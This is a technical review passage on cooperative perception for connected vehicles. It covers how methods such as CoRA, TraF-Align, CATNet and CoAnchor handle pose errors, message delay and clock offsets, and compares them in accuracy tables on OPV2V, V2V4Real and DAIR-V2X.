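CoAlign already sends both boxes and feature maps, but uses the boxes only to correct the pose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the boxes a larger role in *CoRA*. They reason that fusing misaligned feature maps corrupts them in a way that is hard to undo, while a misplaced box is still a valid detection that the software can move.

CoRA therefore has two branches. One fuses selected parts of the feature maps in the usual way. The other receives the collaborator's detection output as a grid, with confidence scores and box measurements for each cell. A network compares this grid with the ego vehicle's own, estimates how well the detections at each location match, and scales the received values accordingly. It also predicts a separate two-dimensional offset for each cell and resamples the grid at the shifted locations. CoRA then combines the scaled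 grid with the resampled one, pools the resulting boxes with those from the feature branch, adjusts the confidence scores and removes duplicates.

This method can shift objects by different amounts, whereas a pose graph forces them all to shift together. That should help when the errors vary across the scene. The method could do worse on an object that only the collaborator detects, because the ego vehicle's grid has nothing there to compare it with and the network has to infer the offset from nearby objects.

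On DAIR-V2X, with noise of 0.4 m in position and 0.4° in heading, the feature branch alone scored 0.537 AP@0.7 and the full system scored 0.586. Without noise, adding the second branch made almost no difference. The abstract gives a gain of about 19% under "extreme scenarios", but in the ablation that figure is the gain over the ego-only baseline without noise. With noise, the gain over that baseline was 14 percentage points.

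The table compares AP@0.7 in the two studies that report an ego-only baseline and use noise of (0.6 m, 0.6°).

| Tested by | Dataset | Method | No noise | With noise | Ego-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OPV2V | V2VNet | 0.740 | 0.504 | 0.703 |
| | | V2VNet with pose regression | 0.854 | 0.826 | 0.703 |
| | | CoAlign | 0.912 | 0.868 | 0.703 |
| Chen and colleagues | OPV2V | V2VNet | 0.822 | 0.395 | 0.685 |
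| | | CoAlign | 0.838 | 0.485 | 0.685 |
| | | CoRA | 0.866 | 0.654 | 0.685 |
| Chen and colleagues | DAIR-V2X | V2VNet | 0.404 | 0.351 | 0.446 |
| | | CoAlign | 0.628 | 0.575 | 0.446 |
| | | CoRA | 0.636 | 0.580 | 0.446 |

In the OPV2V tests by Chen and colleagues, nine of the ten cooperative methods scored above the ego-only baseline at this threshold with exact poses, but all ten, including CoRA, fell below it once noise was added. At AP@0.5, CoRA stayed above the baseline, with 0.845 against 0.808. Its lead over CoAlign was large on OPV2V but only 0.005 on the real recordings of DAIR-V2X.

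CoAlign's results on OPV2V are the hardest to reconcile. It scored 0.868 in one study and 0.485 in the other, under nominally the same noise. Differences in training could plausibly explain the gap. Lu and colleagues trained all their models on noisy poses, while the steep drops that Chen and colleagues report look like those of models trained only on exact poses. If training is the cause, much of the robustness that papers credit to a correction method may come from training instead.

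Results from real roads also give less reason to prefer explicit correction. Lin and colleagues added noise of 1.0 m in position and 1.0° in heading to V2V4Real, where the ego vehicle alone scored 0.220 AP@0.7. CoAlign scored 0.344, but Where2comm, which was designed to save bandwidth and has no pose correction, scored 0.378. Their own alignment network, which also uses earlier frames, scored highest at 0.403. Late fusion, which merged other vehicles' boxes without correcting them, scored 0.156, lower than the ego vehicle alone.

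## Late messages and unsynchronised clocks

Correcting the pose puts a collaborator's map in the right place, but the traffic may have moved since the lidar scan. Three faults can leave two vehicles with data from different moments.

The simplest case is a late message with a correct timestamp. The ego vehicle can subtract the timestamp from the current time to get the age of the map, then estimate how far each moving object has travelled since.

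A clock offset makes the timestamp wrong. If the collaborator's clock is 50 ms ahead, a map that is 120 ms old appears to be 70 ms old, and any correction based on that age leaves out 50 ms of motion.

Sensors can also fire at different moments, even with perfect clocks and an instant radio link. If two lidars each scan ten times a second but out of step, their nearest scans can be up to 50 ms apart. A lidar rotating at that rate also takes 0.1 s to complete a turn, so two vehicles' lidars may scan the same car at different points in their turns. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem between the sensors of a single vehicle and finds that it mainly degrades detection of moving objects.

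If the vehicles' clocks agree, the software can use the timestamps to calculate the delay and the gap between the sensors' capture times, and treat the two together as the age of the map. A clock offset doesn't show up in the message, so the vehicles have to measure it separately.

### From capture to fusion

The delay has several parts:

1. The lidar completes its scan. By then the first points are already 0.1 s old.
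2. The collaborator's network encodes the scan. The original PointPillars took about 16 ms for its whole chain.
3. The software selects and compresses what it will send.
4. The radio waits for a free slot.
5. The radio transmits the data and may repeat lost packets.
6. The ego vehicle unpacks the data and holds it until its own next scan is ready, which can take up to another 0.1 s.

*Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (Han, Wang and Liwang, 2026) divides the radio part of the delay into the wait before transmission and the transmission itself. The simulated vehicles use 5G radios that choose their own slots, and the wait ranges from 5 to 60 ms in good conditions and from 20 to 250 ms on a congested channel.

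Transmission time is the message size divided by the effective data rate. At 10 Mbps, a 3 KB piece of a feature map takes 2.4 ms and a 1 MB map takes 0.8 s. The main delay for small messages is therefore the wait for a slot, while for whole maps it is the transmission time.

### Why moving objects leave ghosts

An object with speed $v$ moves a distance

$$s = v\,\Delta t$$

during a delay $\Delta t$. At 15 m/s, a delay of 50 ms gives 0.75 m. At 7 m/s, a plausible speed for a car turning at an intersection, a delay of 0.8 s gives 5.6 m, which is more than the length of the car.

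For a car 4.5 m long, lengthwise shifts of 0.79 m and 1.5 m lower the IoU to 0.7 and 0.5. At 15 m/s, the car covers these distances in 53 ms and 100 ms. One frame of delay therefore brings a car that only the collaborator detects down to the AP@0.5 threshold. Pedestrians are much slower, but their boxes are smaller, so a shift of 0.2 m lowers the IoU to 0.5. At 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian moves that far in about 140 ms.

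Stationary objects, such as buildings and parked cars, land in the right cells however old the map is, because warping uses the collaborator's pose at capture and the ego vehicle's pose at fusion. If the software mistakenly used the collaborator's newest pose for an old map, these objects would shift too, by the distance the collaborator had driven since capture.

The collaborator's data place a moving car where it was at capture. If the ego vehicle also detects the car, the fused map contains both a current trace and an old one. When the traces are 5.6 m apart, the detector can output a second, ghost car at the old position. When they are 0.75 m apart, they are more likely to blur together and shift or stretch the box. If only the collaborator detects the car, its only trace is in the wrong place, and the ego vehicle has no evidence of its own to contradict it.

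### Setting the clocks

Satellite receivers calculate the time along with the position, which gives vehicles a common clock wherever they have reception. In CooperScene, the satellite signal sets the clock of the C-V2X radio in each vehicle and at the roadside unit. The radio passes the time to the lidar, the camera and the laptop through the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), a standard method for synchronising clocks over a network. Because all the radios follow satellite time, the vehicles don't need to synchronise their clocks with each other directly.

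Sensors with synchronised clocks can still fire at different times, so Wu and colleagues had the lidar trigger the camera with an electrical pulse at the start of each scan. They also avoided the simpler method of timestamping data when it reached the laptop, because network and operating system delays would distort the timestamps.

PTP measures the offset between two clocks by sending messages in both directions. Han and colleagues apply it between vehicles over the radio. The ego vehicle sends a message at time $t_1$ on its own clock, and the collaborator receives it at $t_2$ on its clock. The collaborator replies at $t_3$, and the reply arrives at $t_4$ on the ego vehicle's clock. If both messages take equally long, the collaborator's clock offset is

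$$\theta = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) - (t_4 - t_3)}{2}.$$

Suppose the collaborator's clock is 10 ms behind the ego vehicle's and each message takes 4 ms to arrive. The ego vehicle sends a message when its own clock reads 100 ms, and the collaborator receives it when the collaborator's clock reads 94 ms. The collaborator replies at 96 ms on its clock, and the ego vehicle receives the reply at 110 ms on its own. The formula gives (−6 − 14)/2 = −10 ms, which matches the actual offset.

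Radio messages often take longer in one direction than the other. If the reply took 14 ms instead of 4 ms, the formula would give −15 ms. The error is half the difference between the two travel times, and repeating the exchange doesn't remove it if one direction is always slower.

Clocks also run at slightly different rates. A difference of ten parts per million, typical of the simulated clocks in the same study, adds 0.6 ms to the offset every minute. Han and colleagues therefore track both the offset and the rate with a Kalman filter, which predicts a quantity and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Their filter also estimates the bias from unequal travel times.

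At that rate, a car that loses satellite reception for five minutes in a tunnel accumulates a clock error of 3 ms. An object moving at 15 m/s travels only 4.5 cm in 3 ms, so losing the satellites would usually degrade the pose estimate long before it caused a significant timing error.

The offsets of 30 to 50 ms in V2V4Real and DAIR-V2X are much larger. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 0.45 to 0.75 m in that time. Wu and colleagues report the same range of offsets for V2X-Seq, a dataset of recorded sequences from the DAIR-V2X family, and add that none of the three datasets comes with a rigorous check of its timing. Lidars that rotate out of step could produce offsets of this size, but the figures don't separate that cause from clock errors.

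Wu and colleagues illustrate the synchronisation in CooperScene with pictures of a walking pedestrian from several vehicles. Their dataset also contains some old data, because they replace a lost frame with the most recent valid one.

### Predicting the current map

Once the ego vehicle has the age of a map, it can try to bring the map up to date. *DATA* (2025) writes the underlying assumption as

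$$\mathbf{F}_j(t,\ \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}\,\Delta t) = \mathbf{F}_j(t - \Delta t,\ \mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity at position $\mathbf{x}$ at the time of capture. In other words, the features of a moving car stay the same and travel with the car. The published methods differ mainly in how they get $\mathbf{v}$ and in whether they calculate it explicitly at all.

SyncNet (Lei, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses a series of the collaborator's past feature maps to estimate the map the collaborator would compute now. Its recurrent network processes the maps one at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. If a car's trace has moved two cells to the right in every frame, the network can learn to continue the movement. *IPDA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that SyncNet relies on fixed time steps and performs poorly when the delay varies. A delay of 130 ms,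 for example, falls between one frame and two.

V2X-ViT, also from 2022, takes a single map and its delay. It converts the delay into a set of numbers, adds them to the features and passes the result to a transformer, a type of network that learns how strongly each part of its input should influence the others. It outputs a fused map without separately estimating motion. Its weakness is that one lidar map contains a car's position and heading but no direct measurement of its speed. The network may learn that cars in the middle of a road tend to move and cars at the kerb don't, but it can't distinguish a car at 5 m/s from one at 15 m/s in the same place.

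FFNet moves part of the calculation to the sender. The collaborator, in this case a roadside unit, uses its recent scans to compute the current feature map and the rate at which each number in the map is changing. It transmits both. The ego vehicle then calculates

$$\hat{\mathbf{F}}(t + \Delta t) = \mathbf{F}(t) + \Delta t\,\mathbf{F}'(t)$$

for whatever delay has occurred. This requires very little computing on arrival, and the sender doesn't have to know the delay in advance. But the formula changes the numbers in each cell in proportion to time, which only approximates movement while the shift is small compared with the object's trace. A car that has moved a full length occupies entirely different cells, and a straight-line change in the old ones is a poor description of that.

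CoBEVFlow, from 2023, handles larger shifts and irregular delays. Its inputs are the regions of past maps that probably contain objects, each with its own timestamp. It links the regions that belong to the same object, estimates how the object has moved, and predicts its position at the moment of fusion. The result is a BEV flow map, which gives every cell a shift along two axes. The ego vehicle uses this map to move the received features to new cells. The timestamps can take any value, so the method can represent a delay of 130 ms as easily as one of 100 ms. If it links regions from two different objects, however, it estimates the wrong speed.

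*Latency Robust Cooperative Perception Using Asynchronous Feature Fusion* (Wang and Nordström, 2025) also predicts a flow for delays that aren't a whole number of frames. It uses the flow to guide the fusion of the old maps, without first constructing an up-to-date map.

*TraF-Align* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single shift per cell with a path. For each vehicle, the network combines several past maps and predicts a trajectory field with three numbers per cell. One indicates whether the cell lies on an object's path, and the other two give the direction of movement forward in time. The network uses this field to generate a series of points along the path for each location. An attention layer then combines the old features at those points into the features for the current moment.

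The version in *EgoRefine* (Kong, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 points per location and takes four frames from the collaborator. Besides helping with timing, collecting features from several frames can capture more of an object, since one scan may hit the side of a passing truck and the next its rear.

*CATNet* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges the collaborators' maps first and corrects the timing afterwards. The ego vehicle stores a series of these merged maps. A recurrent unit uses each pair of consecutive maps to estimate the motion, shifts the later map accordingly and blends it with the memory of earlier steps. The ego vehicle's own current map then serves as a spatial reference for the prediction. Two further modules remove noise and pick out the most useful regions. Because CATNet merges first, it needs only one prediction for any number of collaborators. Merging first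 could cause problems if their delays differ widely, since the merged map would already contain several copies of the same car.

### Giving old data less weight

An ego vehicle can also give old maps less weight. Han and colleagues base the weights on the age of information, which is the time since the data were captured. They calculate this age for the moment when a region of the map will be ready for fusion, so it includes the expected radio delay. In their example, the collaborator's clock is 10 ms behind, so a map it stamps 10.20 s was captured at 10.21 s. At 10.25 s the map is 40 ms old, and with an expected radio delay of 25 ms, it will be 65 ms old at fusion.

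Each region then gets three scores:

$$U_{\text{fresh}} = e^{-\lambda A}, \qquad U_{\text{rel}} = e^{-\sigma^2/\tau^2}, \qquad U_{\text{cont}} = 1 + \beta\, o_j (1 - o_i).$$

Here $A$ is the age at fusion and $\sigma^2$ is the remaining uncertainty about the clocks. The collaborator and the ego vehicle assign probabilities $o_j$ and $o_i$, respectively, to an object being in that region. The parameters $\lambda$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ set how strongly each score responds. The full formula also caps the last term. The content score is highest where the collaborator detects something and the ego vehicle doesn't.

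A small network combines the scores into a value $V_j$ for each collaborator, and the software discards regions whose value is too low. The fusion weights for the rest are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{V_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{V_k/T} + \epsilon},$$

where the sum covers all collaborators that supply the region, $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This works well for choosing between a fresh map and an old one. But if only one collaborator supplies a region, the sum has a single term and the weight is close to 1 whatever the age of the data. The threshold is then the only part of the weighting that protects the ego vehicle, which matters because hidden objects are often visible to just one collaborator.

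The same system also shifts the features before it weights them. The network that estimates the shift takes only one map and its age as input, so, like V2X-ViT, it has no direct measurement of speed. *CoDynTrust* (2025) also uses weights, but derives them from the detector's uncertainty about each region.

### Accuracy as the delay grows

Some tests delay the collaborator's data and change nothing else. Kong and colleagues compiled results from such tests on two real datasets. All the scores except EgoRefine's come from the TraF-Align paper. The selection below gives AP@0.5 / AP@0.7. The scores with no added delay still reflect the timing offsets already in the recordings.

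| Dataset | Method | No added delay | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | Ego-only | 0.488 / 0.305 | 0.488 / 0.305 | 0.488 / 0.305 | 0.488 / 0.305 |
| | F-Cooper | 0.669 / 0.334 | 0.622 / 0.276 | 0.580 / 0.263 | 0.539 / 0.250 |
| | V2VNet | 0.671 / 0.355 | 0.620 / 0.291 | 0.581 / 0.279 | 0.546 / 0.268 |
| | V2X-ViT | 0.685 / 0.359 | 0.635 / 0.296 | 0.594 / 0.280 | 0.556 / 0.272 |
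| | TraF-Align | 0.743 / 0.441 | 0.730 / 0.400 | 0.715 / 0.395 | 0.694 / 0.385 |
| V2X-Seq | Ego-only | 0.513 / 0.405 | 0.513 / 0.405 | 0.513 / 0.405 | 0.513 / 0.405 |
| | F-Cooper | 0.695 / 0.500 | 0.659 / 0.450 | 0.627 / 0.432 | 0.600 / 0.417 |
| | V2VNet | 0.714 / 0.519 | 0.673 / 0.466 | 0.638 / 0.446 | 0.598 / 0.421 |
| | V2X-ViT | 0.702 / 0.509 | 0.664 / 0.464 | 0.626 / 0.443 | 0.596 / 0.427 |
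| | TraF-Align | 0.769 / 0.583 | 0.740 / 0.537 | 0.727 / 0.528 | 0.712 / 0.520 |

On V2V4Real, one frame of delay pushed F-Cooper, V2VNet and V2X-ViT below the ego-only baseline at AP@0.7. At 300 ms, all eight older methods in the full comparison were below the baseline. At AP@0.5 they stayed above it even at 400 ms, so the old messages still helped to find cars but no longer to place them accurately.

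Most of the loss in AP@0.7 came early. V2VNet lost 0.087 on V2V4Real over 400 ms of delay, and 0.063 of that came in the first 100 ms. This fits the geometry, since a fast car's detection fails the overlap threshold after about 50 ms and further delay can't make it fail again, while delay never makes a parked car's detection fail.

V2X-ViT's delay encoding brought no visible benefit on V2V4Real. When the added delay rose from zero to 400 ms, V2X-ViT's AP@0.5 fell by 0.129 and V2VNet's by 0.125.

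TraF-Align lost only 0.049, less than half as much. It was also ahead with no added delay, which suggests that some of its lead comes from using several frames. The supplement to *TraF-Align* supports this explanation. Removing parts of the method made little difference with synchronous data, but the complete version was clearly better with a 400 ms delay. EgoRefine, which uses the ego vehicle's current map to guide the prediction, scored on average two to three points higher than TraF-Align at AP@0.7.

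Chen and colleagues tested CATNet on the simulated OPV2V dataset, with delays drawn at random from a range. They also added the same pose noise, 0.2 m and 0.2°, in every row. The scores therefore reflect both noise and delay, but the decline from top to bottom comes from the delay. Scores are again AP@0.5 / AP@0.7, and the ego-only baseline is 0.738 / 0.509.

| Delay | CoAlign | V2X-ViT | MRCNet | CATNet |
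|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 / 0.748 | 0.863 / 0.724 | 0.848 / 0.715 | 0.896 / 0.763 |
| 0–200 ms | 0.709 / 0.517 | 0.774 / 0.580 | 0.836 / 0.647 | 0.856 / 0.673 |
| 0–300 ms | 0.658 / 0.524 | 0.738 / 0.557 | 0.774 / 0.638 | 0.806 / 0.657 |
| 0–400 ms | 0.631 / 0.508 | 0.716 / 0.538 | 0.759 / 0.625 | 0.774 / 0.638 |
| 0–500 ms | 0.610 / 0.495 | 0.697 / 0.530 | 0.738 / 0.615 | 0.756 / 0.624 |

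CoAlign, which corrects poses but not delays, was among the best methods when there was no delay but among the worst when there was. V2X-ViT was less affected by delay than CoAlign was, a more favourable result for V2X-ViT than the one on the real recordings.

CATNet scored highest throughout, but its lead over MRCNet, a 2024 method that also predicts features from motion, shrank to 0.009 AP@0.7 at the longest delays. At those delays, CATNet's AP@0.5 was only 0.018 above the ego-only baseline. Under combined delay and noise, adding CATNet's timing module alone to a basic fusion network raised AP@0.7 from 0.384 to 0.678 on the simulated OPV2V dataset, but only from 0.461 to 0.496 on the real-world DAIR-V2X dataset.

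Han and colleagues tested their weighting on V2X-Sim, another simulated dataset, with up to six participants and a base delay of two frames. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, their method reached a mean average precision (mAP, the average of AP over the object classes) of 0.365, compared with 0.338 for CoBEVFlow and 0.315 for SyncNet. Removing the freshness score clearly lowered accuracy. Removing the clock reliability score did the least harm of the three, possibly because the simulated clocks were already well synchronised. They don't compare these results with an ego-only baseline, so the results don't show whether cooperation was still worthwhile at the longest delays.

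With a base delay of five frames, the score fell to about 0.30, and with seven frames it fell much further. Longer delays are realistic for whole feature maps. Wu and colleagues needed between 0.3 s and about a minute per transmission over C-V2X, depending on the method.

### When the motion changes during the delay

All these predictions continue a movement from the past. For a car driving in a straight line with acceleration $a$, the remaining position error is

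$$e = v(\Delta t - \Delta\hat{t}) + (v - \hat{v})\,\Delta\hat{t} + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\Delta\hat{t}$ is the estimated delay and $\hat{v}$ the estimated speed. The first term comes from the clocks. With an error of 50 ms at 15 m/s, it is 0.75 m, as large as the displacement from an uncorrected delay of 50 ms.

The second term comes from error in the measured speed. If each detected position has a random error of 0.1 m, the speed calculated from two consecutive frames is off by about 1.4 m/s, and a position predicted 0.4 s ahead is off by almost 0.6 m. Fitting a line through four frames reduces this to about 0.2 m. Noise can also make a parked car appear to move, so the correction may shift an object whose position in the old map was right.

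The last term grows with the square of the delay. If a driver brakes at 6 m/s² just after the scan, a prediction at constant speed places the car 0.48 m too far ahead after 0.4 s and 1.9 m too far ahead after 0.8 s. An ego vehicle following that car therefore overestimates the gap just when it needs to brake. A longer history gives a steadier estimate of speed, but it also contains more frames from before the braking.

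Turning adds a heading error. Suppose a car at 7 m/s enters a bend with a radius of 10 m just after the scan. After 0.8 s it has turned by 32°. A straight-line prediction reduces the position error from more than 5 m to about 1.5 m, but it leaves the whole 32° uncorrected. IPDA estimates the curvature of each object's path and assumes larger errors, especially in heading, for objects that are turning. This can help once a turn has begun, but not if the car was still going straight when it was scanned, because the old data then show no curvature.

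The old map also can't contain an object that appeared after the scan. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck during the delay, the map has no features of the pedestrian to move. Han and colleagues give this as a reason for the drop at long delays, since different objects may be present or hidden after half a second. They designed their correction for short delays and leave abrupt manoeuvres to future work.

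The ego vehicle can check a prediction against its own current data only if it detects the object itself. If the object is hidden, the collaborator's next message would reveal an error, but only after the ego vehicle has acted on the prediction. Some designs therefore have the sender, which has newer scans, check the prediction.

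## Position and timing errors together

Most of the tests so far add one kind of error at a time. In traffic, a message that arrives 200 ms late also comes with an imperfect pose, so when an object appears out of place, the ego vehicle has to determine whether the pose error shifted it or the object moved during the delay.

### Why the two errors are hard to separate

Suppose the ego vehicle and the collaborator both detect car $k$. After warping, the received box is offset from the ego vehicle's current box by

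$$\mathbf{r}_k \approx \mathbf{e}_k - \mathbf{v}_k\,\Delta t,$$

where $\mathbf{e}_k$ is the displacement from pose errors, $\mathbf{v}_k$ the car's velocity and $\Delta t$ the delay. The ego vehicle can measure only the total.

If three cars drive in the same direction at 10 m/s and the message is 100 ms old, each received box is 1 m behind the car. A position error of 1 m would look the same. A pose correction based on these cars would shift the whole map 1 m forward, which would put them in the right place but every parked car 1 m off. If the software also matched three parked cars, least squares would give a shift of 0.5 m, and all six cars would be off by that much.

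The ego vehicle can cancel out the effect of motion by storing its own recent boxes and comparing received boxes with those from the same moment. This requires accurate timestamps.

Motion prediction adds the distance travelled to the starting position, so if that position is 0.6 m off, the prediction is too. Pose errors can also look like motion. If the collaborator's position estimate jumps by 0.2 m between two frames 0.1 s apart, a parked car appears to move at 2 m/s, and a prediction 0.4 s ahead displaces it by another 0.8 m.

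Comparing feature maps doesn't settle the question either. Kong and colleagues point out that two aligned maps can still differ because the vehicles see an object from different sides, with different numbers of lidar points or different parts hidden.

Sun, Huang and Cao (2026) measured both kinds of confusion in *CoMET*. In simulation, placing received boxes with an ego pose that was 100 ms out of step reduced AP@0.7 from 0.851 to 0.708, although the message itself wasn't late. On real recordings from V2X-Seq, they estimated a position correction from the objects that a vehicle and a roadside unit both detected. The typical error of this estimate grew from 0.48 m with no added delay to 0.61 m at 400 ms, even though the software had already predicted each object's motion.

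### Correcting the pose, then the delay

An obvious remedy is to correct the pose and then the delay. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CoAnchor* by running CoAlign, which aligns matched boxes, before TraF-Align, which moves old features along predicted paths. They matched the collaborator's boxes with the ego vehicle's boxes from the same past moment, so the cars' motion couldn't distort the pose. The table gives AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 with a fixed delay of 100 ms.

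| Dataset | Method | No pose noise | (0.3 m, 0.3°) | (0.6 m, 0.6°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Ego-only | 0.845 / 0.786 | 0.845 / 0.786 | 0.845 / 0.786 |
| | CoAlign | 0.952 / 0.805 | 0.916 / 0.764 | 0.885 / 0.749 |
| | TraF-Align | 0.967 / 0.921 | 0.895 / 0.738 | 0.841 / 0.690 |
| | CoAlign, then TraF-Align | 0.966 / 0.916 | 0.963 / 0.901 | 0.899 / 0.806 |
| V2V4Real | Ego-only | 0.622 / 0.406 | 0.622 / 0.406 | 0.622 / 0.406 |
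| | CoAlign | 0.699 / 0.403 | 0.616 / 0.349 | 0.552 / 0.334 |
| | TraF-Align | 0.788 / 0.508 | 0.632 / 0.375 | 0.578 / 0.349 |
| | CoAlign, then TraF-Align | 0.732 / 0.439 | 0.682 / 0.411 | 0.607 / 0.374 |

The combination worked well in simulation. On V2V4Real without added pose noise, adding CoAlign lowered AP@0.5 from 0.788 to 0.732, so the correction made the poses worse. With noise of (0.6 m, 0.6°), the combination reached 0.607, below the ego-only baseline of 0.622. It was still better than either method alone at that noise level, so the result is a stronger argument against relying on the combination than against correcting poses.

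Li and colleagues blame inaccurate boxes and wrong matches for misalignment. In one example, a single wrongly matched pair of objects shifted the whole map, and removing that pair visibly improved the alignment. When they compared the objects in each pair at the current time, that pair also agreed least. TraF-Align cannot detect such a mistake, so it carries the misplaced features forward and can create ghosts.

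### How CoAnchor connects the two corrections

CoAnchor uses later observations to decide which matches to trust. Each vehicle detects objects and keeps their boxes from the last few frames to estimate each object's position, velocity and heading.

The software compares the two vehicles' objects at the time of the collaborator's scan. It rules out pairs more than 4 m apart and scores the rest by how closely the two objects match in velocity and in the arrangement of their three nearest neighbours. It then finds the best one-to-one assignment and gives each matched pair $k$ an initial weight $q_k$ between 0 and 1.

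It then looks for the shift and rotation $\Delta T$ that best align the pairs' short trajectories:

$$\min_{\Delta T} \sum_k q_k \sum_{\kappa=0}^{L} \rho\left(\lVert \Delta T\,\mathbf{p}_{j,k}^{\,u-\kappa} - \mathbf{p}_{i,k}^{\,u-\kappa} \rVert\right).$$

Here $u$ is the time of the scan, $\mathbf{p}_{j,k}$ and $\mathbf{p}_{i,k}$ are the collaborator's and the ego vehicle's positions for the object, and $L$ is the number of earlier frames, three by default. The penalty $\rho$ grows with the square of the distance up to 0.5 m and linearly after that. The solver repeats a weighted least-squares fit, lowering the weight of points that fit badly. A point 2 m off gets a quarter of the weight of one within 0.5 m. The software leaves the pose uncorrected if there are fewer than three matched trajectories.

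Next, it moves every received object forward to the present at constant velocity, with its heading unchanged. Where the ego vehicle currently detects the same object, the software compares the prediction with that detection using the normalised innovation

$$d_k^2 = \boldsymbol{\nu}_k^T S_k^{-1} \boldsymbol{\nu}_k.$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\nu}_k$ contains the differences in position and heading, and $S_k$ is their expected covariance, so a given difference adds less to $d_k^2$ when the uncertainty is large. If $d_k^2$ is at most 7.815, which should hold for 95% of correct matches, a Kalman filter corrects the prediction with the ego vehicle's detection.

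This limit is loose. With the published parameters, a 200 ms delay and the highest possible initial weight, a position difference of almost 2.4 m still passes if the headings agree. Finer distinctions come from the next step, which sets new weights

$$q_k^{\text{new}} = q_k \exp\left(-1.5\,(d_k^2 + h_k)\right),$$

where $h_k$ measures how badly the two trajectories disagree over the recent frames. In the same example, with $h_k = 0$, a difference of 0.5 m lowers the weight to 0.59 and a difference of 1 m lowers it to 0.12. The software calculates the pose again with the new weights, by default once.

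Finally, it warps the feature map with the corrected pose. For each received object, it moves the rectangle of cells around the old box to the predicted position. The ego vehicle then fuses the adjusted map with its own.

The software also keeps objects that only the collaborator detects, although it can't check their predicted positions. The pedestrian behind the truck would therefore stay in the map, along with any error in the pedestrian's predicted movement.

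### Accuracy with both errors

Li and colleagues compared seven cooperative methods without added errors and in three hard settings. The hard settings combine 100 ms of delay with noise of 0.9 m and 0.9°, 200 ms with 0.6 m and 0.6°, and 300 ms with 0.3 m and 0.3°. ERMVP is a 2024 method designed to save bandwidth and tolerate noise. CoAnchor and TraF-Align use different single-vehicle detectors, so there are two ego-only baselines. Scores are AP@0.5 / AP@0.7.

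| Dataset | Method | No added error | 100 ms, 0.9 m, 0.9° | 200 ms, 0.6 m, 0.6° | 300 ms, 0.3 m, 0.3° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Ego-only (TraF-Align) | 0.845 / 0.786 | 0.845 / 0.786 | 0.845 / 0.786 | 0.845 / 0.786 |
| | Ego-only (CoAnchor) | 0.831 / 0.724 | 0.831 / 0.724 | 0.831 / 0.724 | 0.831 / 0.724 |
| | CoAlign | 0.966 / 0.913 | 0.865 / 0.742 | 0.859 / 0.728 | 0.832 / 0.714 |
| | TraF-Align | 0.972 / 0.937 | 0.823 / 0.694 | 0.859 / 0.725 | 0.903 / 0.786 |
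| | CoAlign, then TraF-Align | 0.970 / 0.929 | 0.860 / 0.763 | 0.902 / 0.812 | 0.938 / 0.860 |
| | V2X-ViT | 0.957 / 0.875 | 0.773 / 0.601 | 0.759 / 0.559 | 0.686 / 0.523 |
| | CoST | 0.972 / 0.937 | 0.510 / 0.321 | 0.479 / 0.278 | 0.426 / 0.269 |
| | ERMVP | 0.966 / 0.940 | 0.636 / 0.486 | 0.575 / 0.430 | 0.479 / 0.366 |
| | CoAnchor | 0.969 / 0.921 | 0.959 / 0.894 | 0.952 / 0.880 | 0.944 / 0.864 |
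| V2V4Real | Ego-only (TraF-Align) | 0.622 / 0.406 | 0.622 / 0.406 | 0.622 / 0.406 | 0.622 / 0.406 |
| | Ego-only (CoAnchor) | 0.599 / 0.404 | 0.599 / 0.404 | 0.599 / 0.404 | 0.599 / 0.404 |
| | CoAlign | 0.726 / 0.430 | 0.513 / 0.328 | 0.536 / 0.332 | 0.583 / 0.343 |
| | TraF-Align | 0.806 / 0.523 | 0.553 / 0.353 | 0.582 / 0.351 | 0.628 / 0.375 |
| | CoAlign, then TraF-Align | 0.748 / 0.449 | 0.563 / 0.362 | 0.610 / 0.377 | 0.662 / 0.409 |
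| | V2X-ViT | 0.783 / 0.515 | 0.519 / 0.354 | 0.538 / 0.362 | 0.598 / 0.376 |
| | CoST | 0.741 / 0.500 | 0.495 / 0.306 | 0.518 / 0.320 | 0.580 / 0.358 |
| | ERMVP | 0.784 / 0.526 | 0.516 / 0.347 | 0.532 / 0.346 | 0.598 / 0.368 |
| | CoAnchor | 0.777 / 0.506 | 0.678 / 0.450 | 0.670 / 0.441 | 0.667 / 0.435 |

CoAnchor scored highest in all the hard settings. On V2V4Real with the largest pose noise, it was the only method to beat the ego-only baselines. Without added errors, TraF-Align led it by 0.029 AP@0.5 on V2V4Real. At 300 ms, CoAnchor beat the simple combination by less than 0.01 AP@0.5 on both datasets.

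Even CoAnchor lost most of the benefit of cooperation when delay and noise were added to real data from V2V4Real. Cooperation raised its AP@0.5 by 0.178 without added errors, but by only 0.071 with 200 ms of delay and noise of 0.6 m and 0.6°.

On OPV2V with noise of 0.3 m and 0.3°, TraF-Align's AP@0.7 rose unexpectedly from 0.738 at a delay of 100 ms to 0.786 at 300 ms, the same as the ego-only score. Li and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to give very old messages less weight, which removes some harmful features along with useful ones.

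Much of CoAnchor's lead comes from something other than the feedback loop. On V2V4Real with 200 ms and (0.6 m, 0.6°), it scored 0.662 AP@0.5 without feedback, 0.670 with one round and 0.670 with two. The simple combination scored 0.610. Removing parts of CoAnchor in the same setting on OPV2V gave similar results:

| Version | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without box histories in the initial matching | 0.925 | 0.816 |
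| Without correction by the ego vehicle's current detections | 0.940 | 0.853 |
| Without feedback to the pose | 0.943 | 0.867 |
| Complete | 0.952 | 0.880 |

Differences in training may explain part of the lead. CoAnchor and CoAlign were trained with pose noise of (0.2 m, 0.2°) and no delay, while TraF-Align and the combination were trained with delay but no pose noise. CoST and ERMVP were trained with neither.

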